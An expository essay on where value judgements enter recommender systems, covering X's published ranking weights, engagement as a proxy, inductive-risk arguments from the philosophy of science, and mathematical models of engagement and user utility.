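# Where values enter recommender systems: data, objectives, evaluation and interfaces

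## How a recommender system works and where choices are made in it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as posts, videos, songs, news stories, films or goods in a shop, usually without a search query. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Amazon introduced the first widely known online recommender system in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s. One reason was the volume of posts. Instagram said that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. It then replaced its chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first, with one that ranked posts by how likely each user was to respond to them.

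People want different things from recommender systems, and these can conflict. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of a value as what a person or group considers important in life. This includes entertainment, privacy, accurate information and fair exposure for artists. A network that lets everyone post freely will leave some users feeling threatened. Software that infers an illness from a person's reading could offer her early help but would reduce her privacy. Engineers, managers and designers settle such conflicts while they build the system, mostly by choosing data fields, numbers and screen layouts.

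### One request for a feed

X (formerly Twitter) has published the code of its "For You" feed, so we can use a request to that feed as an example. Suppose a user, Ana, opens the app.

X holds too many posts to score each one while Ana waits, so the software first makes a fast, rough selection, which engineers call candidate generation or retrieval. As X (2026) explains in the notes to its code, the software collects recent posts from the accounts Ana follows and adds posts by strangers that match her history of likes, replies and shares. It then drops duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts by people she has blocked and posts containing words she has muted. A few thousand candidates enter this process, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X released in August 2026. Instagram's Explore page narrows its selection further, with only 100 items reaching the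 last ranking stage, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*.

For each remaining candidate, a machine-learned model estimates what Ana would do if the post appeared on her screen. X's model makes about sixty estimates per post, including the chance that she likes it, replies, opens the link, follows or blocks the author, or reports the post, and how many seconds she would spend looking at it. A ranking formula turns the estimates into a single score, and the software sorts the posts by score.

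The order changes again before Ana sees it. If one author has several posts near the top, X keeps the first at its full score but cuts the second to 62.5% and the third to 43.75%, so that no single person fills the feed. Another rule lowers posts that are too similar to each other. Separate checks remove spam, gore and deleted posts. The software selects 50 posts to display 35, which allows for the ones those checks remove.

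Ana's phone then shows a list of posts with buttons under each one, and with advertisements, suggested accounts and sometimes a survey question in between. She scrolls, pauses, likes one post and closes the app. X records her engagement, which means any recorded action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Engineers train later versions of the model on these records and those of other users, so the posts X selects now affect its later predictions. Engineers first need to correct the records for each post's position, because people pay more attention to posts near the top of a list, and a like on the first post is therefore weaker evidence of interest than a like on the tenth.

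Companies have long built recommenders as such a sequence of stages, but some have begun to merge the stages. *TGR* (2026), a paper by engineers at the Chinese company Tencent, explores replacing the separate models for each stage with a single model that generates recommendations directly. Such generative models still mostly serve as the retrieval stage of an ordinary sequence, as *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) notes, and only sometimes replace all of it. A merged system can do without a visible list of weights. Its designers instead add a round of training that rewards the model for good recommendations. Somebody still has to decide what earns a reward, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes where the rewards come from in different systems: a learned model of users' preferences, direct feedback from users, or a function that engineers write for the task.

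### Predicting what a user will do

Nearly all recommenders on the major platforms predict how a user will respond to an item from how similar users responded to similar items. They measure similarity mainly by behaviour. Two users are similar if they engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts are similar if many of the same people engaged with them. Age, language and location help when a user has no history yet, and a post's topic helps while the post is new.

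Narayanan illustrates the method with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each video. Most cells are empty because each user has come across only a tiny fraction of the videos. Suppose that each video is funny, informative, both or neither, and that each user likes one or both of these qualities. Then a few numbers per user and per video will reproduce the filled cells and give a guess for the empty ones. Matrix factorisation, which became famous through a million-dollar contest Netflix opened in 2006, finds such numbers from the table alone. It doesn't label them "funny" or "informative", because prediction doesn't require labels. Many newer systems represent users and posts as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a short distance between a user and a post suggests a good match.

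Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their behavior on more than half a million videos. Such records can reveal personal traits that nobody asked about. Some Black users of Netflix complained that the company was choosing film thumbnails by race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask its members for their race. Narayanan points out that both could be right, because viewing history correlates with race closely enough for software to pick up the pattern. Recommender systems are accurate in aggregate, at finding which posts will do well with which kinds of people, but their predictions for any one user and post remain poor. On most platforms people engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and on TikTok with slightly more than one in twenty.

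### The ranking formula

The predictions alone do not put posts in order. One post may be likelier to get a like and another likelier to get a reply, and something has to fix how much each counts. The general formula is:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a is an action on the company's list, such as a like or a report. P(a | u, i) is the model's estimate of the probability that user u will take action a if the system shows item i. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight wₐ, which is positive for actions the company wants and negative for those it does not. The sign Σₐ means that the software adds up the results for all actions. For something measured in amounts, such as seconds of viewing, an expected amount replaces the probability.

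X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. In an invented example, Ana has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it, which gives the photograph a score of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. She has a 4% chance of liking a political provocation and a 2% chance of replying to it, which gives 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, so the provocation ranks first. With a reply weight of 1, the photograph would score 0.06 and the provocation 0.04, so the photograph would rank first. The photograph would also rank first under the published weights if Ana had a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting the provocation, because that would take about 0.05 off the provocation's score.

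The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, so a report by one person does not cancel hundreds of likes by others. Some readers of the code mistakenly concluded that it does. Reports need a large weight to affect the ranking because they are rare.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the core of a real formula is typically a weighted sum of this kind, but the full version often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and draws on both leaked and published company documents. Many of the further terms are quality scores, which rate an item, for instance as spam or as informative, regardless of who is looking at it.

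### Where people choose

Between Ana's request and the next version of the model, people make decisions about the data, the objective, the evaluation and the interface.

Recommender systems use two broad kinds of data: implicit feedback, which is taken from behaviour without asking, such as watch time, and explicit feedback, which is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating or a survey answer. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views, rather than the site's thumbs-up buttons and surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more records of viewing. A like falls somewhere between the two. The user presses the button deliberately, but other people can often see it, and it may be more a greeting to a friend than a verdict on the post.

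The objective is what the designers train and weight the system to favour. X, for example, raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other, which favours conversation between acquaintances. The objective also depends on choices other than weights. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) compares feeds by how their designers handle four trade-offs she describes as hard: active response over quiet watching, narrow interests over broad appeal, unfamiliar material over familiar, and recent items over old ones.

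Companies use evaluation to decide which changes to a recommender to keep. Engineers usually begin with offline evaluation, which tests the recommender on stored records of users' past behaviour. They then run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed version and are compared with the rest. Stray and colleagues describe a news service that wants its readers to see a wider range of political views. If the test shows more diversity but less engagement, staff from different teams have to negotiate how large a loss of engagement they will accept. They may then limit how far later changes can reduce diversity.

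The interface determines what users can see and do, and how much effort each action takes. Instagram's parent company, Meta, found in 2021 that only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the setting on themselves. When the counts were hidden from the start, 35% left them hidden.

### Why companies rank by engagement

Beyond clicks, companies want revenue and users who come back, and some also have civic goals. These aims don't help software choose between two posts at a given moment. If Ana is still using X in six months, nobody can tell which of the thousands of posts she saw in the meantime kept her there. Engagement, by contrast, can be recorded for every post she sees, even if the record is only that she scrolled past. Narayanan gives this as the reason almost every social media recommender has engagement as its primary objective.

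Engagement is thus a proxy, something people measure in place of what matters because they cannot measure that directly. Proxies can mislead for ordinary reasons. For example, if older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

A deeper difficulty is that what people do may not show what they want. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The two often differ. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it. Stray and colleagues list several reasons why behaviour may not reflect an underlying preference, including cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations.

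Survey answers shift with the wording of the question, and on a five-point scale companies find it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5. Few users ever see a survey, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a weak correlation, about 0.2, with the real answers. One clear advantage of surveys over engagement is that a company can give them to a random sample of users, whereas a small minority of users often produces most of the clicks and comments.

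### Four meanings of "maximise"

Companies pursue different measures at different levels, so critics who often say that platforms maximise engagement and companies that often answer that they care about something longer-lasting can both be correct. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels, and describing them requires two terms. Retention is how far users keep coming back, measured, for example, by the number of daily active users. A holdout is a random group of users from whom the company withholds certain changes for a long time, so that it can measure the lasting effects of those changes.

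| Level | What people use it for | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Setting targets for the whole company or for a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | Judging a team's work, usually over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout | Change in views, daily active users and quality |
| Launch goal | Deciding whether to release one change, usually after a test of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality |
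| Ranking formula | Ordering the items in a single feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A choice that looks good at one level can look bad at another. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. After a month, the users in the group were more active and had about 0.4% more post views, so a team whose launch goal was more views would have had grounds to release the change. After two years, the users in the group were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid in style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group.

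The same problem can arise in offline tests, which are run before any user sees a change. Netflix (2024) reports that a new model may do better in these tests on the proxy it is trained to optimize, but do worse on members' long-term satisfaction once it is running. Its engineers may then keep the model and revise the proxy until the offline and live results agree, because Netflix does not take the mismatch as proof that the model is bad.

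In principle, a company could remove the conflict by calculating the weights that best serve its own goal of bringing back the most users in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want to do this but have no agreed method. Finding the weights by experiment would take many large, long trials, so a company can test only a small part of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use give more precise estimates, but heavy and light users differ in ways the records do not capture, which biases the estimates and is hard to correct. Even a company with a single clear aim must therefore set many of its weights partly by judgement, and it may revise them often. X changed its weight for a predicted "not interested" response four times between August and early December 2026, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

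## Arguments that technical choices carry values

A company that sets its weights partly by judgement could still say that the judgement is purely technical, like a builder's choice of a safety margin for a beam. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether technical judgement can be separate from ethics. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that moral, social and political values guide what scientists study and how society uses the results, but hold that such values should play no part in judging what the evidence shows. Most of this dispute also applies to the people who build recommender systems, because they too draw conclusions from incomplete evidence.

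### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner thought that the usual arguments against the ideal were weak. Scientists choose problems they care about, and they have prejudices like everyone else, but a defender can reply that the choice of a problem comes before the science and that prejudice is a fault to correct. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, looked for values in the reasoning itself. Set out in steps, much as Henschen does in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, his argument runs:

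1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough.
3. How probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly an ethical question.
4. Therefore scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argues that a factory inspector should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

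The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term inductive risk for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel considered this risk only at the moment of acceptance, but Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also run it earlier, when they choose a method and when they classify and interpret their data. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins, which are widespread pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error.

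Douglas gives values an indirect role. They help decide how much evidence is enough, but they never count as evidence themselves. For example, a manufacturer's wish that dioxins were harmless is not evidence that they are harmless.

### A threshold for demoting false posts

Platforms face this trade-off when they demote suspected misinformation, which means showing it lower in the feed. Suppose that software estimates the probability that each post is false, and that the company demotes every post above some threshold. In an invented batch of 10,000 posts, 1,000 are false. Two possible thresholds give these results:

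| Threshold | False posts demoted | False posts missed | Accurate posts demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 600 | 20 |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the lower threshold is better, with 420 errors against 620. If demoting an accurate post is three times as bad as missing a false one, the higher threshold is better, with a weighted total of 600 + 60 = 660 against 200 + 660 = 860.

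The general rule is short. Let p be the probability that a post is false, m the harm of missing a false post and d the harm of demoting an accurate one. Demotion does less expected harm when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × d, which is the same as:

p > d / (d + m)

If the harm of a wrongful demotion, d, equals the harm of a missed falsehood, m, the threshold is 0.5. A company that uses 0.9 acts as if a wrongful demotion were nine times as bad as a missed falsehood, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Statistics can supply the table and the rule, but not the values of d and m. These harms also vary from post to post, since a false cure for a child's illness can do more damage than a false rumour about a film star.

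Accuracy figures obscure the value judgment involved in choosing a threshold. The classifier in the example is 95.8% accurate at the lower threshold and 93.8% accurate at the higher one, while software that never demoted anything would be 90% accurate.

Meta publicly made a choice of this kind in January 2025. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would require much higher confidence from its filters before taking posts down. He called this a trade-off: Meta would catch less bad material but mistakenly remove fewer innocent people's posts. The company also changed its ranking. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, saying that Meta was dropping most demotions based on predicted rule-breaking and would require greater confidence for the rest.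 Zuckerberg's complaint that the filters make too many mistakes is a reason to build better filters, but raising the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for another.

Developers set the threshold late in their work. In *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, Domínguez Hernández and Owen (2022) used ethnography to study how developers build misinformation classifiers. They identified points in development where a different decision could have changed the results, and named undue censorship and the reinforcing of false beliefs among the possible harms. This fits Douglas's view that people take inductive risks well before they accept a conclusion.

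Inductive risk also affects judgements about whole models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, whose scores suggested that these outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may pass up more effective policies. The opposite mistake would lead them to expect too much of prediction and misdirect public money. An engineer interpreting an offline test takes a similar but smaller risk, because she may release a worse recommender or discard a better one.

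### Choosing what to represent and what to measure

Before software can estimate anything about a person, somebody has to decide which facts about that person it will receive. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, a paper mainly about the kinds of explanation people can give for a prediction, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines a hiring program that rejects a job applicant called Nora. The program represents Nora only as a set of measured features, and a different set could have produced a different recommendation.

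Suppose that Ana is trying to give up gambling. Her feed's records show that she lingers on betting videos, but no field records that she wants to stop. A more accurate model of her viewing will then recommend more betting videos to her. The company could add a field for such goals, but this would reduce her privacy. Whether or not it does so, its choice favours something that Ana may care about.

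People also have to decide what counts as success. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) approach this through what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "intelligent" and "healthy", which both describe and evaluate. Some psychologists have tried to avoid disputes over what intelligence is by studying Spearman's g, a statistical factor common to performance on many different mental tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this still involves value judgements, because researchers have to choose which tasks and abilities matter and what would show that a test is valid. A common standard for validity is that the test predicts outcomes people consider important.

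Platforms use thick concepts too, such as "quality", "clickbait" and "meaningful". An engineer can define quality precisely as the predicted answer to a survey question, but that precision does not help to decide whether posts that score well deserve to rank higher.

A well-known case from American health care shows how much can depend on which quantity a system predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped select patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, and its users treated that prediction as a measure of need. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so their predicted costs were lower. The software predicted costs well and did not use race as an input. The error was using cost as a proxy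 for need. When the researchers trained versions on measures of health instead, more Black patients qualified for the programme.

Reading time has a similar fault as a proxy, because it makes slow readers look more satisfied than they are. A bad proxy is harder to detect in a feed, though. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with independent signs of illness, such as the number of a patient's chronic conditions, but there is no agreed independent measure of how much good a feed does.

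Even the standards engineers use to compare types of model can favour some interests. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became popular alongside a habit of testing models where data and computing power are plentiful. Such tests favour organisations that already have both and give little weight to privacy or energy use. YouTube similarly chose to train on completed views because it had so many of them.

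### Defences of the value-free ideal

Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and report them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses, and that whoever acts on a probability should weigh the consequences. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too weak for inoculating children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" which use people have in mind. A law of nature bears on countless decisions, so the consequences of being wrong about it vary from one decision to another.

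Ranking formulas often work much as Jeffrey recommends. *Recommended Selves* (2026) reproduces a simplified formula that subtracts 7 times the probability that a post is low-quality news, so a post with a 20% probability loses 1.4 points and one with an 80% probability loses 5.6. Nobody has to declare either post low-quality, so Jeffrey is right that software can rank posts without accepting a hypothesis about each one. But the company still has to weigh the two kinds of error, and it does so when it picks 7 rather than 3 or 14.

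Rudner argued against this kind of defence that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability is right, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. That reply may work for an individual. But a company has to decide that a model's estimates are reliable enough to release, and the model may have learned them from posts that reviewers had already labelled true or false. Both the release and the labelling involve accepting or rejecting a claim.

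Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner's first premise but disputed the third. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984, first published in 1960), he argues that scientists can and should accept hypotheses without letting their own preferences affect the assessment. Standards for acceptance could come from the aims of inquiry, which Hempel, for example, described as reliable, extensive and systematic knowledge.

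Levi's position is persuasive for a fact-checker, who should call a claim false because the evidence is against it and never because people would be better off not believing it. It is less helpful to a platform deciding whether to demote a post. Demotion affects the post's author and audience, so a good standard for believing that the post is false does not settle whether to demote it.

Companies can try to put Jeffrey's view into practice by having engineers predict and managers decide. In 1982 the philosopher Ernan McMullin proposed a similar division for science, in which the people who apply the results are responsible for weighing the consequences. Douglas objects that others treat a scientist's word as authoritative and act on it. She also points out that decision-makers never learn of many risks that scientists took along the way. For instance, an engineer who prepares viewing records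 must decide whether swiping away from a video after two seconds means the user disliked it or means nothing. The manager who later sets the weight on predicted dislikes may never hear of that decision.

Even an engineer who tries to report everything has to choose what to include. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. The table of thresholds above, for example, gives a manager two options and leaves out all the others. Dividing the work is still useful, because a manager who sees both error counts can question the choice, whereas one who receives a finished threshold probably won't. It reduces the number of value judgements that engineers make unnoticed, but some will remain.

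### Neutrality and deference to behaviour

Many engineers would say they avoid these judgements by letting users decide. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes two principles that he believes guide Facebook's engineers. He infers them from the system's design, leaked documents and attitudes common among technologists. The first is neutrality towards content, which means that the system should not favour or penalise posts for their content unless they break the rules or come close to it. The second is that "the algorithm knows best". If someone proposed showing more work-related posts during office hours, an engineer might answer that people may secretly want to waste time at work, and that if they do want work posts, the software will learn this on its own. Narayanan also notes that the list of things Facebook demotes keeps growing.

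There are good reasons to want neutrality. Politicians of all parties accuse platforms of bias, and few people would want an engineer to decide which opinions succeed. A formula with no term for a post's political side gives some protection against that.

Deferring to behaviour still requires decisions that behaviour cannot settle. Whether Ana saw the photograph or the provocation first, for example, depended on the weight given to replies, which her predicted behaviour did not determine. A company also has to decide how long to measure behaviour, since Facebook's trial of a formula with fewer quality terms gave opposite results after a month and after two years. Mathematical models can show under what conditions ranking by engagement departs from what users want, but the company still has to choose.

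A rule that treats all posts alike can also have very unequal results. Narayanan reports that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of the views. If users prefer to engage with some kinds of people, the software can amplify that preference, and authors who learn to provoke reactions gain an advantage over those who don't. Facebook's engineers apply the same rule to jokes, medical advice and news. Journalism and science have their own standards of accuracy and fairness, and procedures for applying them, such as peer review. Narayanan argues that ranking by engagement ignores these standards and uses a logic suited to entertainment, so that treating all posts alike favours those that are good at getting a response.

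### The chronological feed

Researchers use the chronological feed as a baseline because it is simple and well defined. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), which compares six simulated recommenders, treats newest-first order as a minimal rule with no personalisation and no weight for popularity. Critics of engagement ranking often propose the chronological feed as the neutral alternative, but a simple, well-defined rule is not necessarily fair.

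Narayanan points out that newest-first order is an algorithm too, and argues that it also favours people who already have a large audience and reproduces users' demographic biases. He offers no measurements for this, but a simple example shows how the order can favour authors who post often. Suppose Ana follows twenty friends who each post once a day and two news outlets that each post forty times a day. Her feed gains 100 posts a day, 80 of them from the outlets. If she reads the newest 30, about 24 will be from the outlets, even if she cares more about her friends. The outlets could increase their share by posting more.

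Ana can predict what the chronological feed will show her and change it by unfollowing an outlet, and the feed works without a record of her behaviour. Somebody who prefers it for these reasons is giving weight to predictability, control and privacy, and accepting a lower chance that Ana will see what her friends wrote.

### Effects, motives and justification

People who disagree about whether a design is neutral are often making different claims. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes four ways a choice can involve values: values can justify the choice, motivate it, cause it, or be helped or harmed by it. For recommender systems, it helps to separate three claims.

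A choice **has effects on values** if it helps or harms something people care about, whatever its makers intended. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds as inherently value-laden, with the values now entering as a by-product of ranking by engagement. A feed can carry these values even if no engineer holds them.

A choice **expresses someone's values** when the people behind it had a value in mind or followed a rule that reflects someone else's. Ward gives the example of a policy adopted by the US National Institutes of Health in 2015 that encouraged biomedical researchers to report data by sex. The policy arose from concern about the exclusion of females from research, and it shaped the work of scientists who did not share that concern or even know of it. Similarly, an engineer may raise a weight only because her team has a target for daily active users.

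A choice **needs ethical justification** if its makers owe others a reason that takes account of the interests at stake. A programmer might show the newest posts first because that order is the easiest to code. This choice affects friends and news outlets even though the programmer wasn't expressing an opinion about either. Once the company can foresee the effects, it needs a reason for accepting them.

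The randomizer reply, an objection that Ward discusses, shows why the separation matters. The objection is that scientists could always avoid a value-laden choice by tossing a coin. Suppose that X had tossed a coin to choose between reply weights of 1 and 5. The choice would not have depended on anyone's values, but it would still have determined whether Ana saw the photograph or the provocation first, and the company would still have needed a reason for leaving that to chance.

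The argument from inductive risk mainly supports the claim about justification. It gives a reason why a threshold of 0.9 needs a defence in terms of the consequences of error, but it does not show what the people who set the threshold cared about. Rudner limited his own argument in a similar way. He analysed what accepting a hypothesis involves, and left it to sociology and psychology to find out whether scientists in fact make such value judgements.

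## Mathematical models of ranking by engagement

An engineer who ranks by engagement to let users decide assumes that people spend the most time on what is best for them. Platforms record what users do but not how much it benefits them. A mathematical model includes both, so researchers can work out when engagement and benefit rise together and when they don't. Economists call a person's benefit, by some stated standard, that person's utility. Choosing the standard is also a value judgment, and the models below use different standards.

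### A user with two sides

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. It can still harm them because it infers their preferences from their behavior. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

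Suppose that Ana sees one item after another. Her deliberate side decides whether to open the app, and its interests count as her utility. Her impulsive side reacts faster. Four quantities describe her situation:

- v is the average benefit of an item to her deliberate side while that side is still interested.
- W is what she would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that her deliberate side is still interested.
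- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

Her session has two phases. At first she wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave but stays for as long as each item hooks her, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average and costs her W each time. Adding the phases gives:

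expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She opens the app only if her expected utility is not negative. Otherwise she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

In an invented example, let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. Ana wants five items on average and gains 2 × 5 = 10 from them. The platform then tries more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness p | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
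|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 if she came | 0 | 0 |

Every row except the last meets the condition for opening the app, so the company sees Ana's sessions grow longer until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where utility has fallen to zero. Here that happens at p = 10/11, with 15 items.

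A longer session can also mean that the user benefits more. If nothing is moreish but the span rises to 8/9, Ana again watches nine items, but she gains 18 from them instead of 6. A company that knows only the length of her session cannot tell these cases apart.

Removing everything moreish is not always best either, because a gripping video may also be a better one. If each item's benefit is 3 + p, Ana's utility peaks at about 11.5, when moreishness is about 0.55. Her sessions are longest when moreishness is about 0.94, where she watches nearly 20 items but her utility is zero.

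Ranking by session length works well under some conditions. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above a, and that the benefit of all content stays within b of some typical level v₀. Let T be the session length with the content that is best for Ana. A company that maximises session length then costs her at most:

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.1, b = 0.05, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 0.84, compared with a utility of about 10.

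The same equations can predict the effect of a design change. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low moreishness, low benefit and high span, and show that a user responds to a mixture of items as she would to their average. Suppose the company starts from the row with p = 0.9 and replaces one item in ten with a reminder that has p = 0, v = 0 and q = 0.99. Ana's session falls from 14 items to about 10, including the reminders, and her utility rises from 1 to about 5.

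The model depends on Ana predicting her own sessions accurately. If she can't, she may keep opening the app at p = 0.92 and lose 1.5 on an average visit, and the company won't be warned by her leaving. The model also treats Ana's deliberate side as the real Ana, a perspective Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly adopt. This choice greatly affects her calculated utility. If her enjoyment of the unwanted items counted too, and was worth 1 per item, as much as she would gain elsewhere, her utility would stay at 10 however long she watched.

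### Gaps without impulsiveness

Even if Ana has no impulsive side, the content that she watches longest can give her less utility. Suppose she wants to repair a tap. She watches five items of a short series of videos with v = 3 and q = 0.8, and gets a utility of 10. She watches ten items of a padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and gets a utility of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a higher span and a lower benefit per item.

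*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies users who always choose what is best for them. At each visit, the platform recommends two items, and the user takes one of them or does something else. Popular items benefit everyone a little, while niche items benefit a few people a lot. If 2% of users love niche items, those users gain 49 from each one and everyone else loses 1, so the average gain across users is zero. The model adds random item-to-item variation in taste to these figures.

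Engagement here counts one point whenever the user takes a recommended item, whether its utility to her is 1 or 49. If lovers of niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so the platform never learns who would have loved one. Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with a mixed one that begins with one item of each type and drops the niche items for users whose choices suggest they dislike them. For a patient platform, which gives next period's results 99% of the weight of this period's, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a platform that cares only about the present, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%. These percentages apply when the minority who love niche items is very small. For a patient platform, nearly all the gain goes to that minority, and most users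 would notice hardly any difference.

Even a company that knew which items were best for people could not simply recommend those. In Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, each option has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

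In this invented example, Ana's λ is 0.4:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling through another app | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Revising for an exam | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |

If Ana would otherwise scroll through another app, recommending the documentary fails because she scrolls anyway and gets an enrichment of 2, when the drama would have given her 6. If she would otherwise revise, which has an enrichment of 10, the drama takes her away from it, and the platform serves her best by recommending nothing. To apply this, a company would need to know what Ana does when she is not using its service, which would reduce her privacy. Anwar and colleagues apply their results to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, whereas on X or Instagram people have consumed most posts almost as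 soon as they see them.

### Choosing the weights

Session length is a single measure, but most platforms predict many actions and have to combine them. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask which weights would be best for users and for the people who produce the items. Their model has one user and two producers, each with one item. On reflection, the user would prefer one item to the other. The company predicts several actions for both items and uses a ranking formula to put one first. The actions differ in three properties:

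- Value-faithfulness, F, is how much likelier the user is to take the action on the better item than on the worse one.
- Noisiness, σ², is the variance of the error in predicting the action. It tends to be larger when the company has fewer records.
- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs a producer to get more of the action without improving the item.

The user's utility is the probability that the better item comes first. If the prediction errors for different actions are independent, the best weight for each action a is proportional to:

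Fₐ / σₐ²

Suppose that a survey answer has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.08, while a like has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.02. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 5 and 10, so the like should get twice the weight of the survey answer, although it is only half as faithful. With these weights, the better item ranks first 92% of the time, compared with 89% when the weights are proportional to faithfulness alone and 84% when either signal is used on its own.

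The rule can also justify a large weight on a rare action. Suppose that users report the better of two posts in 1 of every 10,000 views and the worse one in 3, and that they like the better one in 6% of views and the worse one in 5%. If the company estimates each rate from the same number of views, the variance of each estimate is roughly proportional to the rate. The negative weight on a predicted report should then be about five times as large as the positive weight on a predicted like.

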